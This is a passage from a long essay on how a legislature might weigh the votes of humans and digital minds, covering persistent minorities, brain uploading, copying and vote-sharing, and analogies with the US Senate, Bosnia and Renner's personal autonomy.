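Christiano distinguishes this from the tyranny of the majority. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well but follow an idea of good treatment that the minority does not share. A benevolent digital majority might conclude that humans would be healthier in a few well-run cities, and then cover the countryside with solar panels. Humans could have excellent medical care but live in a world that made no sense to them.

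In Christiano's view, people have an interest in correcting for the biases of others and in feeling at home in the world. Voters who win some of the time can do both to some extent, but a persistent minority can't, even if its members' votes have the same weight as everyone else's. Its members can see that the political process keeps setting back their basic interests, so the process publicly treats them as inferiors and loses some of its authority over them.

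The protection argument therefore starts from the same concern as the status argument. A person can be a lesser citizen because her vote counts for less than other people's or because it never affects the outcome. Equal vote weight fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

A group that nobody can leave is not necessarily a persistent minority, though. Women in America are a counterexample. The four justices in *Frontiero* acknowledged that women were not a small and powerless minority in the abstract, although there were then no women in the Senate and only 14 in the House. Women rarely vote as a bloc, so they belong to winning and losing coalitions all the time. Humans would be a persistent minority only if they regularly faced a united digital side. If digital minds disagreed about taxes, war and religion as much as humans do, human votes would often decide the outcome.

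Reserving seats by kind could make such a division more likely if only humans elected the human legislators. Letting everyone vote for every seat, as Lebanese districts do, would reduce this problem, but the bigger group could then choose the smaller group's representatives. This has happened in one of Bosnia's two regions, where Bosniaks and Croats choose from the same list of candidates for the presidency. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022, and the main Croat parties complain that he won because of Bosniak votes.

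The first persistent minority would also probably be digital. If there were a million digital minds and 8 billion humans, digital minds would have about one vote in 8,000, and humans might be nearly unanimous on whether owners could delete digital minds. Anyone who wants special protection for humans once they are outnumbered should be willing to offer it to digital minds while they are the minority. Few humans would offer them half the seats in parliament. Humans might more reasonably offer secure rights and perhaps a veto over laws on deletion, but it would then be hard to explain why humans should get more when they become the minority.

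### Equal moral status and different treatment

Both arguments assume that digital minds matter as much as humans do. Shulman and Bostrom state two principles, taken from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that would support this assumption. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two such beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

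The principles apply only to beings that are otherwise alike, such as a human and a faithful emulation of a human brain. A mind that manages a power grid and has no experience resembling a human's might have the same moral status as a human, or a higher or lower one, but the principles can't determine which.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal moral status does not require the same treatment in every respect. A hospital may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, and a mother may help her own child before a stranger's, without anyone thinking that the other person matters less. In another of their examples, someone illegally mass-produces copies of a mind. The law might restrict the copies' political power, even though similar minds with a different origin had more, to remove the incentive to make copies and limit the consequences.

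That reason applies to copies made to win elections, and would not justify giving every digital mind's vote less weight. Bostrom and Shulman allow more scope for unequal weight when they add that the principles may have to be limited to fit a politically feasible and broadly acceptable framework. This is realistic, but any privileged group might say the same about reforms it dislikes. Bostrom and Shulman see the principles' most important function as preventing digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, so a compromise that produced such a caste would defeat the principles' purpose.

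In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad's case for giving a vote to Emma, their imagined AI system, rests on her humanlike interest in having a say. This is a strong objection to giving her no vote, but its implications for giving her a tenth of a vote are less clear, since she would still have some say. Her developer could also train her to be content with a vote that counts for less, but Bradley and Saad are suspicious of consent that a company has engineered, especially if the arrangement mainly benefits someone else.

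Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject ranking persons by how much they have of the qualities that make them persons. They follow Rawls, for whom anyone who has those qualities to a minimum degree is a full equal, and having more of them makes no difference. They compare a society that based AI systems' standing on their degree of sentience to a caste system. They also reject simply extending existing human rights to artificial persons, whose needs and way of life would be so different from ours. Their view leaves room for a different voting rule, as long as it responds to those differences and does not imply that artificial persons are worth less.

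The usual way to find a fair rule is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position, which Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Americans could do this for the Senate, since they might end up living in any state. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that it would work between humans and artificial persons, because the chooser must be able to work out what someone in each position would accept. She need not share that person's feelings, but she needs some grasp of how they live and what they want. A Californian can manage this for someone in Wyoming but may be unable to do it for an artificial person, whose way of life could be very unlike hers and which might have no inner life at all. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also note that an AI system trained on a vast amount of human writing might understand the human position much better than humans understood its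 own.

A person behind the veil also can't weigh the risks without knowing roughly how likely she is to turn out human. That depends on how many digital minds there will be, which depends on the rules she is choosing. A constitution that rewards copying will produce more copies, which makes her more likely to be one.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also question whether both sides would need an agreement. Rawls assumed that people are similar enough in power that none can dominate the rest, which gives everyone a reason to cooperate on fair terms. Minds that can easily copy themselves and survive indefinitely may need humans much less than humans need them. If so, a guarantee that seems fair to both sides when they adopt it might last only as long as the stronger side chooses to honour it.

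### Does protection require equal seats?

If both sides honour their constitution, humans could have several kinds of protection without getting half the seats. In a legislature of 100 members, humans might have 9 seats and digital minds 91, roughly in proportion to populations of 8 billion and 80 billion.

The simplest option is a list of rights that ordinary laws can't override, such as rights to life, to property and to refuse to be uploaded. Everyone's vote could then have the same weight. But whoever writes the list would have to anticipate threats that don't exist yet, and judges, who might be biased, would have to interpret it. Bosnia reduces that risk by reserving three of the nine places on its constitutional court for foreigners, whom the president of the European Court of Human Rights selects. Humans and digital minds might have no neutral outsiders to ask. Rights would leave Christiano's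 problem largely unsolved, because humans could be safe and still lose every vote on what kind of society to live in.

Another option is a voting system that lets a minority win occasionally. The economist Alessandra Casella has proposed storable votes, which members can save and use on the decisions they care about most. Suppose the legislature considers 11 bills and each member has 11 votes. The nine human members could put all 99 of their votes on one bill. If the 91 digital members each put one vote on every bill, the humans would win that bill by 99 to 91, even though every member's vote has the same weight. But if the digital members guessed which bill the humans had chosen, nine of them could each move one more vote to it and win by 100 to 99. Storable votes would therefore help humans when the majority was indifferent to the bill, but not when it was determined to beat them.

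A veto over vital interests would be more reliable. The legislature could decide most questions by majority, but a law on certain subjects would also need the support of most human members. Five of the nine could then block it. The number of human seats would hardly matter, so the legislature would not need to give every human vote ten times the weight of a digital one. Bosnia's constitution has a veto like this in addition to equal seats. If three of a people's five delegates declare a proposal destructive of that people's vital interest, the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates.

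It is hard to decide what counts as vital, and Bosnia's constitution does not define the term. If the delegates of another people dispute the claim, a committee with one member from each people tries to settle it. If the committee doesn't agree within five days, the constitutional court takes up the question. A short, precise list of subjects would be harder to abuse but might omit something important. A vague list could grow to cover everything, and humans, with 9 percent of the seats, could then use the mutual veto against any legislation. Digital minds might reasonably regard that as worse than an even split, which would at least make humans' power explicit.

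Equal seats would help humans get new laws they need, such as funding for hospitals that only biological beings use, whereas a narrow veto could only stop laws. If neither side could pass anything without the other, humans could refuse to vote for a budget until it included the hospitals. The constitution could meet part of this need by guaranteeing humans a fixed share of tax revenue, although its drafters could not foresee every law humans might want. The case for equal seats would then rest on the value of bargaining over everything else, including many questions on which humans have no more at stake than digital minds do.

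## Would uploading open the line between humans and digital minds?

Uploading might one day let humans become digital minds. If a woman could have her brain copied into a computer and go on living there, the two groups might seem less like castes and more like California and Wyoming, which people can move between. Whether she could do so depends partly on engineering and partly on what it takes for a person to survive. Even if she survived, her vote would count for less afterwards, whereas a Californian's vote counts for more after a move to Wyoming.

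### How close is brain emulation?

To upload someone, scientists would have to map how the cells of her brain connect, work out how each cell and connection behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer, connected to a real or virtual body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour and not just the behaviour. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate her style but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

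Brain mapping has gone furthest in fruit flies. In 2024, researchers published a complete map of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In June 2026, another team added the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, followed in September, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reported.

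Human brains are much larger. The biggest piece mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives before compression.

Estimated costs are falling quickly, though. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay based on a year of research, reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, expected a complete map of a mouse brain to cost more than $7 billion and take up to 17 years. The essay suggests that new techniques could now cut this to about $100 million and five years. It also predicts that a human brain will run on a computer, probably within the next few decades.

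A map of a brain's connections does not contain everything a working model needs. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that such a map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signals are or how they change with learning. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording the brain while the person was alive. But nobody has recorded over 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a nematode worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals, so modellers would have to infer much of what a human brain does from its structure.

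In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited result. The brain model uses simplified neurons and largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The fly walked with the help of existing software trained to imitate real flies, and the team set by hand how strongly signals from the brain affected it.

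Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington published a project it had begun in December, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team had trained a virtual fly body to walk using a model of a worm's nervous system. If that is possible, a walking virtual fly is weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, agreed that the company had not made a full copy of a fly.

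The model has some scientific value. It builds on a 2024 study in which researchers stimulated a model brain's sugar-sensing neurons and traced the activity to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When they activated the predicted cells in living flies, some predictions were right and others were wrong, as Троицкий вариант — Наука reports. That is progress, but very far from copying one particular fly, with its own memories.

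*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay about the announcement, notes that many fly neuroscientists had thought a true upload was probably decades away. Eon still plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. A constitution that gave uploads a special status would need such tests even more than scientists do, because the diary model could also claim to be somebody's upload.

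### Would the person survive?

Suppose engineers solve all these problems, and Maria, who has a failing heart, decides to upload. She might wake up inside the computer, or she might die and leave behind a mind that remembers her life.

The usual argument that a person would survive uploading is that she consists of her memories, character and plans, all of which would continue. David Chalmers offers a further argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If surgeons replaced 1 percent of Maria's brain every month with electronic parts that do the same job, her brain would be fully digital after 100 months, but it would be hard to point to a month in which she died. If she survives the slow version, it seems odd that a faster one would kill her. This argument has some force, but it can't settle the question, because a slow poison can also kill someone without a clear moment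 of death.

The case against survival begins with a scan that leaves Maria unharmed. She is still in her hospital bed while a mind with her memories runs on a computer down the hall. If a doctor offered to kill her painlessly because she had already survived elsewhere, she would surely refuse. If the other mind is not Maria while she is alive, it is hard to see how killing her could turn it into her.

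Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. Even if the copy is not strictly Maria, it may preserve nearly everything she has reason to care about in her own survival. Other philosophers think this misunderstands what we are. Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism, and an organism cannot move into a computer. John Searle doubted that running a program could produce a mind, any more than simulating a storm could make anyone wet. Bostrom and Shulman reject Searle's view. They also hold that emulation can be survival, but they do not argue for this.

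Most philosophers who have a view doubt that a person would survive uploading. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and 27 percent favoured survival. Opinion was more evenly split on a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, which 40 percent considered death and 35 percent survival. So some philosophers seem to object to computers in particular rather than to copying.

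We could not find out who was right by uploading a few volunteers, because a mind with Maria's memories would sincerely report that she had survived whether or not she had.

If Maria did not survive the upload, nobody has moved between the groups. There is one fewer human and one more digital mind, and the new mind is as unable to become human as any digital-born mind. The law could still treat it as Maria and let it keep her house. But this wouldn't help a human who believed that uploading was fatal, because she would think the only way to change groups was to die and let someone else have the vote.

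### Moving towards the lighter vote

Even if people survive uploading, it would not help to defend unequal votes, because it would move them from the group with heavier votes to the group with lighter ones. A Californian who moves to Wyoming multiplies the weight of her Senate vote by 66.8. But if there were 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds, and each group had half the seats, a human who uploaded would cut the weight of her vote to a tenth. Digital-born minds, who would start with the lighter votes, could not become human to gain heavier ones.

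The argument from movement was that people whose votes count for less have less to complain about if they can get votes that count for more. Uploading lets only people whose votes already count for more switch groups. In old-regime France, a nobleman could lose his rank by going into certain trades, such as shopkeeping, but that did not answer a shopkeeper who wanted the same rights as a nobleman.

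A defender could reply that uploading would still change how humans use their power. Young people support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. Similarly, a human who hopes to upload in her seventies has a selfish reason to oppose laws that let companies delete digital minds, because she may become one herself.

This might affect some laws. But if most people agreed with most philosophers about survival, few would expect to upload, and fewer still would vote with that in mind. Humans who did expect to upload could also protect themselves with laws that covered only uploads, which would not help a digital-born mind that managed a power grid. In any case, the reply gives humans a reason to use their heavier votes considerately, but no reason why they should have heavier votes.

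The line would be more open if digital-born minds could move into biological bodies. Someone would have to grow a human body and shape the connections in its brain to match the mind. Nobody knows how to do this. Current methods map the connections in dead tissue, which is very different from building them in living tissue. Many digital minds might also be too large or too strange to fit into a human brain.

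If the technology worked and a tenth of the 80 billion digital minds took bodies, there would be 16 billion humans and 72 billion digital minds. A human's vote would then count 4.5 times as much as a digital mind's, down from ten times. The newcomers would dilute the advantage they came for, as migrants to Wyoming would. A digital mind could cheat by sending one copy into a body and leaving another running, so that it voted in both units. An honest one might have to give up its speed, its backups and most of its way of life, and could object as strongly as a Lebanese Muslim told to become a Christian for the sake of a vote.

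### Return, cost and pressure

Someone who dislikes Wyoming can go back to California. An upload could not go back, at least with current mapping methods, which require cutting a dead brain into very thin slices. With a harmless scan, Maria would not have moved at all. She would still be in her hospital bed with her old vote. The human population would be unchanged, and there would be one more digital mind.

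Uploading would also be very expensive at first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm map of 1986 and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost per neuron fell another 165-fold, as it has since the worm map, each brain would still cost $52 billion. New methods could bring costs down much faster, but the first people uploaded would probably be very rich or have a government or company paying.

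The cost of uploading is less objectionable as a matter of voting rights than the cost of qualifying was in Rhodesia, because it would keep humans from a lighter vote, while Rhodesia's kept Africans from a heavier one. But the first people to upload would also be those most able to afford copies of themselves. Uploads would need a computer to keep running in order to stay alive, so one who ran out of money could be in more danger than a migrant who lost her job in Cheyenne.

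If uploading became cheap, humans might be pressured into it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition from digital minds could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to keep a human alive. They consider a basic income for everyone, but if digital minds multiplied and received the same payment as humans, the payment would eventually have to fall below what a human needs. Someone who uploads because they can no longer afford food has not freely chosen to join the digital population. If seats were split evenly between humans and digital minds, digital legislators could also block a larger payment for humans.

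The pressure to upload could also come from other humans. Humans would hold half the seats however many of them were left, so each time one uploaded, the votes of the rest would count for slightly more. If half of them uploaded, each remaining human's share of total power would double. Humans who wanted more influence would have a reason to encourage others to upload, or to vote against benefits that let poorer people stay biological.

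### What happens when uploads make copies?

A person who moves to Wyoming adds one voter there, but a person who uploads and is then copied could add hundreds to the digital unit. The table shows what would happen under an even split if every upload joined that unit and every copy had a full vote.

| | Biological humans | Digital minds | Weight of a human vote relative to a digital one |
|---|---|---|---|
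| Nobody uploads | 8 billion | 80 billion | 10 |
| Half of humans upload | 4 billion | 84 billion | 21 |
| Half upload, and each becomes 100 copies | 4 billion | 480 billion | 120 |
| All but a million upload, without copying | 1 million | 88 billion | 88,000 |

In the second row, almost all the change comes from people leaving the human unit. Halving the number of humans raises the ratio from 10 to 20, and adding 4 billion uploads to the digital side then raises it only to 21. In the third row, most of the increase comes from copying. Each of the 4 billion humans who stayed has 120 times the vote weight of a digital mind, although none of them has done anything to deserve it.

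The digital-born minds would suffer most from this. There would still be 80 billion of them, but they would make up only a sixth of the digital unit and hold a twelfth of all power, down from half. The uploads would hold five-twelfths, so uploads and biological humans together would hold eleven-twelfths. Uploaded humans would swamp the digital-born minds in the only unit where those minds have seats, even though the fixed human share is meant to stop digital minds from swamping humans.

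People who can afford to copy themselves may gain political power by uploading. If one person uploads and nobody else does, her vote falls to a tenth of its old weight. But if she becomes eleven copies that always vote the same way, together they carry slightly more weight than she did as a human. A person who uploads but is too poor to make copies loses political power.

As more people upload, fewer voters share the human half of the legislature. If nobody made copies, the inequality in representation would match that between Wyoming and California once about 84 percent of humans had uploaded. If a million humans were left, they would hold half of all power, despite numbering less than twice the population of Wyoming. If only 100 were left and the legislature had 100 seats, they would have one seat for every two people, and together they could block any law affecting 88 billion other minds.

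Britain once had a similar problem. Old Sarum, an abandoned hill settlement, kept two members of Parliament until 1832, though almost nobody lived there. Parliament could abolish its seats because Old Sarum had no veto. A constitution could try to prevent the same problem by reducing the human share of representation as the human population fell. But the last few million biological humans would then lose their protection when they were most vulnerable.

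### Which unit would an upload join?

These calculations assumed that an upload joins the digital unit. A constitution could instead keep uploads in the unit they came from, or let them choose. In the case where half of humans upload and each becomes 100 copies, which rule applies makes a very large difference.

| Rule | Size of the human unit | Biological humans' share of that unit | Weight of a vote there relative to one in the digital unit |
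|---|---|---|---|
| Present make-up | 4 billion | 100% | 120 |
| Origin | 404 billion | 1% | 0.2 |
| Choice, if uploads spread out until votes weigh the same | 242 billion | 1.7% | 1 |

The simplest rule classifies uploads by what they are made of now, which keeps the human seats for people with biological bodies. This makes sense if the seats exist to protect clean air, farmland and hospitals, which uploads do not need. But Maria then loses nine-tenths of her vote weight during an operation that leaves her memories and opinions unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a digital mind very unlike a human may deserve different treatment, but they point out that this reason does not apply to emulations of human brains. The rule also needs a cut-off for gradual replacement. If Chalmers's surgeons replaced 1 percent of Maria's brain a month, somebody would have to decide in which month she stopped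 being human, and her vote weight would drop by nine-tenths at that point.

Under the rule of origin, Maria and her copies stay in the human unit. This treats uploading as something that happens to a person, not as a reason to demote her. But in the 100-copy case, biological humans would be only 4 billion of the unit's 404 billion members. The share meant to protect them would leave them with about 0.5 percent of all power, less than the 0.8 percent they would have if every mind in the country had one equal vote. A vote in the human unit would also weigh only a fifth as much as a digital-born mind's.

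Origin is hard to define as well as to check. An upload might edit half of its memories, merge with a digital-born mind and then copy itself. Like the ancestry rules for voting in Hawaii and New Zealand, the constitution would have to specify how much human origin is enough. It would also give different votes to two identical minds if engineers had made one by scanning a brain and the other from scratch. This conflicts with the principle that origin alone does not affect moral status, although equal status need not mean an equal vote.

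Letting uploads choose their unit would suit someone like Maria, who might feel that she belonged to both groups or neither. If uploads cared only about vote weight, they would join whichever unit gave them heavier votes until votes in both units carried equal weight. Biological humans would then make up less than 2 percent of their own unit.

A united bloc of uploads could do better by splitting its members between the two units. It would need just over 4 billion in the human unit to outvote the biological humans, and just over 80 billion in the digital unit to outvote the digital-born minds. With 400 billion copies, the uploads could win both majorities, so neither group's veto would protect it from them. Even 22 copies each would be enough. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly did something similar in 2001 with only a few changes of label. Making each upload's first choice of unit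 permanent would not prevent this, because the bloc could plan the split in advance.

Copying is the main reason the rules of origin and choice fail so badly. If each person who uploaded remained a single mind, biological humans would still make up half of the human unit under the rule of origin. So a good rule for copies might matter more than which of these three rules we use.

### Should copies share one vote?

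If Maria became 100 copies who had to share her vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, each would have a hundredth of a vote. In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about democracy among uploads, one contributor proposed the same thing and pointed out that total voting power would stay constant.

Sharing votes works very well with the rule of origin. In the 100-copy case, the 400 billion uploads would have 4 billion votes in total, the same as the biological humans, so each group would control half of the human unit. Without sharing, the uploads would control 99 percent and the biological humans 1 percent. Sharing also stops the uploads from taking over both units under the rule of choice, because their 4 billion votes cannot outweigh the 80 billion in the digital unit.

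Shared votes help less if uploads join the digital unit. A biological human's vote would weigh 21 times as much as a digital-born mind's, which is much better than 120 times but still twice the ratio before anyone uploaded. It would also weigh 2,100 times as much as the vote of one of Maria's copies. Shared votes remove the effect of making copies, but they cannot make up for there being fewer people left in the human unit.

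Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy may be a new person or another instance of the original, and whether a hundredth of a vote is fair depends on which it is. If all 100 copies are Maria, she is entitled to one vote between them. If they are 100 different people, 99 of them have each lost most of a vote because of a decision Maria made before they existed.

Time probably makes a difference too. On the first day, the copies share every opinion and memory. After twenty years, one may be a nurse on Mars and another a banker in Lagos, and they may vote for different parties. Identical twins begin as one embryo, and each gets a vote. Copies differ from twins, however, because they start with the same political opinions and may have been made to win an election.

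One contributor to *Ideas wanted* suggested giving copies full votes after a moderate waiting period, much as children wait until they are 18. Another replied that people could design copies not to diverge, so a billionaire could make a million copies and wait for them all to qualify. Testing how much each copy had changed would not help much, because a copy could change its favourite colour and musical taste but keep its politics. A test of political opinions would be worse, because the government would give extra votes to copies that disagreed with their originals.

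A rule that copies share one vote would also have to cover copies that the original did not make. Bostrom and Shulman worry about people who copy digital minds without permission. If a thief made 99 copies of Maria and the law divided her vote among all 100, her enemies could nearly disenfranchise her by stealing a file. Making the thief share his own vote would be fairer to Maria, but that would not work if the thief were a company, which has no vote. The law would also have to decide what happens when a copy dies. If its hundredth of a vote went back to the others, they would gain from deleting a copy that disagreed with them.

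If human uploads have to share votes, it is hard to see why digital-born minds should not. Suppose the 80 billion digital minds were all copies of 1,000 original designs. If each design and each human had one vote, the 8 billion humans would easily outvote the designs and would need no fixed share to protect them. This would solve the problem of mass-produced voters, but it would also give the 80 billion minds less political power between them than a small town, even if they had since lived separate lives.

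## Which reasons for equal weight apply to kinds as well as places?

Most defenders of the Senate give reasons other than the freedom to move to Wyoming. They say that equal seats were a condition of forming the union, that they protect the states' power to govern themselves, or that a second chamber improves the laws. They may add that small states rarely act together, that some groups have a larger stake than their share of the population, or that sharing power keeps the peace. Whether anyone can upload makes little difference to these reasons, but each rests on an assumption about the units represented that may hold for fifty states and fail for two kinds of being.

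### A founding bargain

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, the small states opposed any plan to distribute the seats in both houses by population. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut wanted one house to represent people and the other to represent states. According to Teaching American History's *Partly National, Partly Federal*, he saw no other ground for a compromise and warned that without one the meeting would be "worse than in vain". In a debate reproduced in Teaching American History's *CC Day 32*, Benjamin Franklin said that the small states feared for their liberties if votes were proportional, and the large states feared for their money if votes were equal. He advised both to give something up, as a carpenter trims two planks to make them fit. The Convention adopted the compromise on 16 July.

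People have a reason to keep a bargain, even one they wouldn't make today, if both sides existed at the time, could have refused, and got something in return. The original thirteen states roughly met these conditions as political bodies, although most of their residents had no say. States that joined later accepted the terms when they joined.

Humans and digital minds would find it much harder to strike such a bargain. Humans would be in the best position to demand guarantees before many digital minds existed, but at that point they would have hardly anyone to bargain with.

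Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that humans could agree on among themselves in advance about how to divide future resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Humans would take 0.01 percent and leave the rest to super-beneficiaries. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would find this 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 percent of it would equal everything humans have now. People with very different values can therefore all do well by agreeing to the compromise before they know whose values will prevail.

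This compromise works for wealth because even a tiny share of an enormous fortune is a lot of money, whereas a tiny share of the votes may give its holders no influence if everyone else votes together. So the compromise supports leaving humans some wealth and finding a way to protect it, which might not require giving them half the seats. Shulman and Bostrom think protecting the wealth is harder than dividing it.

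Digital minds created later would not have agreed to any of this. A baby born in Los Angeles never agreed to the Senate either, but nobody designed her to like it, and she can grow up to campaign against it. Humans could design digital minds to want to uphold human privileges.

Shulman and Bostrom compare this with genetically engineering children to have particular desires, which would trouble many people even if it were safe. But they note that parents can leave a child's genes alone, while programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also be torn between the desires her parents chose and her own, a conflict that engineers might be able to avoid when making a digital mind.

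These differences suggest that engineering a mind to accept human privileges need not make it unhappy, but they don't show that its consent makes the privileges fair. A company that can build minds happy to accept half the seats can also build minds happy to accept one seat, or none. Their consent would look the same in each case, so we can't use it to judge which division is fair. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that engineered consent reliably protects AI systems.

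A founding bargain could still bind the humans who made it and any digital minds who were free to refuse. To bind later minds, it would need to give them a real chance to change the terms. The United States Constitution is a poor model for that, because it forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

### Self-government

The American states had governments before they had a federal union. William Samuel Johnson of Connecticut made this point at the Convention, according to *Friday, June 29*, Madison's notes of that day's debate. Johnson argued that the states were political societies and needed some power of self-defence if they were to go on existing. Equal seats in the Senate would help them stop the federal government from taking over their work.

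James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected, asking whether the delegates were forming a government "for men, or for the imaginary beings called States". But the states were more real than he suggested, since they had courts, debts and militias. Humanity as a kind has none of these, and no legislature.

Johnson's argument also assumes that a unit can make laws that mostly affect its own members. Wyoming can do this because it governs a territory. Its speed limits apply only to people driving there. Humans and digital minds would live in the same places and use the same power lines, so neither could govern itself in quite this way.

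The Austrian socialist Karl Renner worked on a similar problem. In the Austro-Hungarian Empire, Germans, Czechs and other nationalities lived in the same towns, so any border would have left some of them on the wrong side. In *State and nation* (1899), Renner proposed organising nations as associations of people. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes him writing in 1902 that "the person is closer to other people than to the soil". Under his proposal, citizens would declare their nationality, and each nation would run its own schools and cultural institutions wherever its members lived.

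This idea became known as the personality principle. *Accommodating National Diversity within States* credits the legal scholar Josef Lukas with perhaps its most precise definition, from 1908: "separate legal treatment based on nationality on one and the same territory". A group can therefore govern part of its life without having a territory, as Estonia's German and Jewish minorities did when they elected councils to run their own schools under a 1925 law of this kind.

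But Renner combined personal autonomy with territorial autonomy, as Arzoz describes in *Karl Renner’s theory of national autonomy*. A German and a Czech can send their children to different schools, but they can't drive on the same street under different traffic laws.

Humans and digital minds could divide some of their affairs in the same way. Humans could make their own rules about childbirth and burial, and digital minds could make theirs about merging, backups and editing memories. But many cases would involve both groups. If a digital surgeon killed a human patient by mistake, both would have reason to want the trial in their own courts. If an upload stayed married to a biological man, someone would have to decide whose divorce law applied.

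Even the internal affairs of digital minds might need outside supervision. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison or torture a digital mind on a private computer without anyone noticing. They think society will need the ability to govern what happens on any hardware that can run such minds. One of their suggestions is a digital inspector that reports any crimes and then erases its memories of everything else.

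Even where self-government is a reason for equal weight, it doesn't justify an equal vote on everything. A nation can run its own schools without having an equal vote on the army and the railways. Franklin's 1787 proposal took account of this difference by giving each state an equal vote on questions that affected its sovereignty or its authority over its own citizens, and on the appointment of federal officials. On taxes and spending, each state would vote in proportion to what it paid into the treasury.

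The sovereignty part of Franklin's plan would suit humans and digital minds fairly well. Each kind would have an equal vote on any law that took power from its own institutions, and human hospitals would stay under human control. The money part would be dangerous for humans because digital minds might soon pay nearly all the taxes.

### Mixed interests

Equal Senate seats would be much more harmful if small states always voted together against large ones, but they rarely do. A defender can therefore say that equal seats give small states some extra power without putting any one group in charge.

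On 30 June 1787, James Madison used the same observation to argue against equal seats. He accepted that any group in danger of attack should have a constitutional means of defence, but he denied that small states were such a group. He said the deepest division was between North and South, and that it came partly from climate but mainly from "their having or not having slaves". If a defensive power was needed, he argued, both of those interests should have it.

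Madison had even thought of doing this by having one house represent states according to their free inhabitants and the other according to all their inhabitants, counting slaves as if they were free. The North would have had the advantage in the first house and the South in the second. Enslaved people could not have voted for either, so counting them would only have given more power to their owners. Madison held the plan back partly because he did not want to stress a conflict that was already likely to arise, and partly because the two houses would have unequal powers.

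Later events supported his view of the main division. For three decades before 1850, Congress kept the numbers of free and slave states roughly equal, although the free states had more people. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and both times the ban failed in the Senate. On this question the Senate worked much like a chamber with two units, and it protected slavery by protecting the slave states.

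Whether humans and digital minds would divide as sharply depends partly on how people design digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of these minds to work as administrators, advisers and personal assistants, with closer ties to particular humans than those humans have to strangers overseas. A digital mind that helped run a school in Leeds might vote with the teachers there.

Designers could also make the division much sharper. Bostrom and Shulman note that copies of an AI system would have identical motives if the system's goals do not refer to itself. A million copies of a mind that wants to cure malaria would all want the same thing, but they would be rivals if each wanted to be rich.

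On many subjects, such as foreign policy or noise at night, some humans and digital minds would probably ally with each other. In a legislature with nine human members and 91 digital ones, the humans would then have real influence. If they voted together, they would decide the outcome whenever between 42 and 50 digital members supported a bill. But alliances between the two kinds would be less likely over the deletion of digital minds, or over how much farmland data centres could use.

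A defender of equal seats therefore faces much the same problem as Ellsworth. If alliances often form across kinds, an even split does little harm, but humans hardly need it. If they rarely do, humans would become a persistent minority and need protection, but an even split would let each side constantly obstruct the other.

Madison's unused plan suggests a way to protect both sides without reserving seats for either. One house could count every digital mind, and the other could count all copies of the same design as a single voter. If there were 80 billion digital minds made from 1,000 designs, they would dominate the first house and humans would dominate the second. Designers could try to get around this by making each mind slightly different, so someone would still have to decide which minds counted as copies.

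### A second look at legislation

A second chamber can catch mistakes and slow down a panicked majority. It does this best if its members see things differently from the first chamber's. *Federalist* No. 62 (1788), which historians usually attribute to Madison, recommended the Senate partly for this reason, since a law would need the support of a majority of the people and then of a majority of the states.

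With fifty states, no single state has a veto. A senator who dislikes a bill has to find allies, and the bill's supporters can always look for votes elsewhere. If every state's senators voted together and each state was equally likely to support or oppose a bill, a given state would decide the result about 11 percent of the time.

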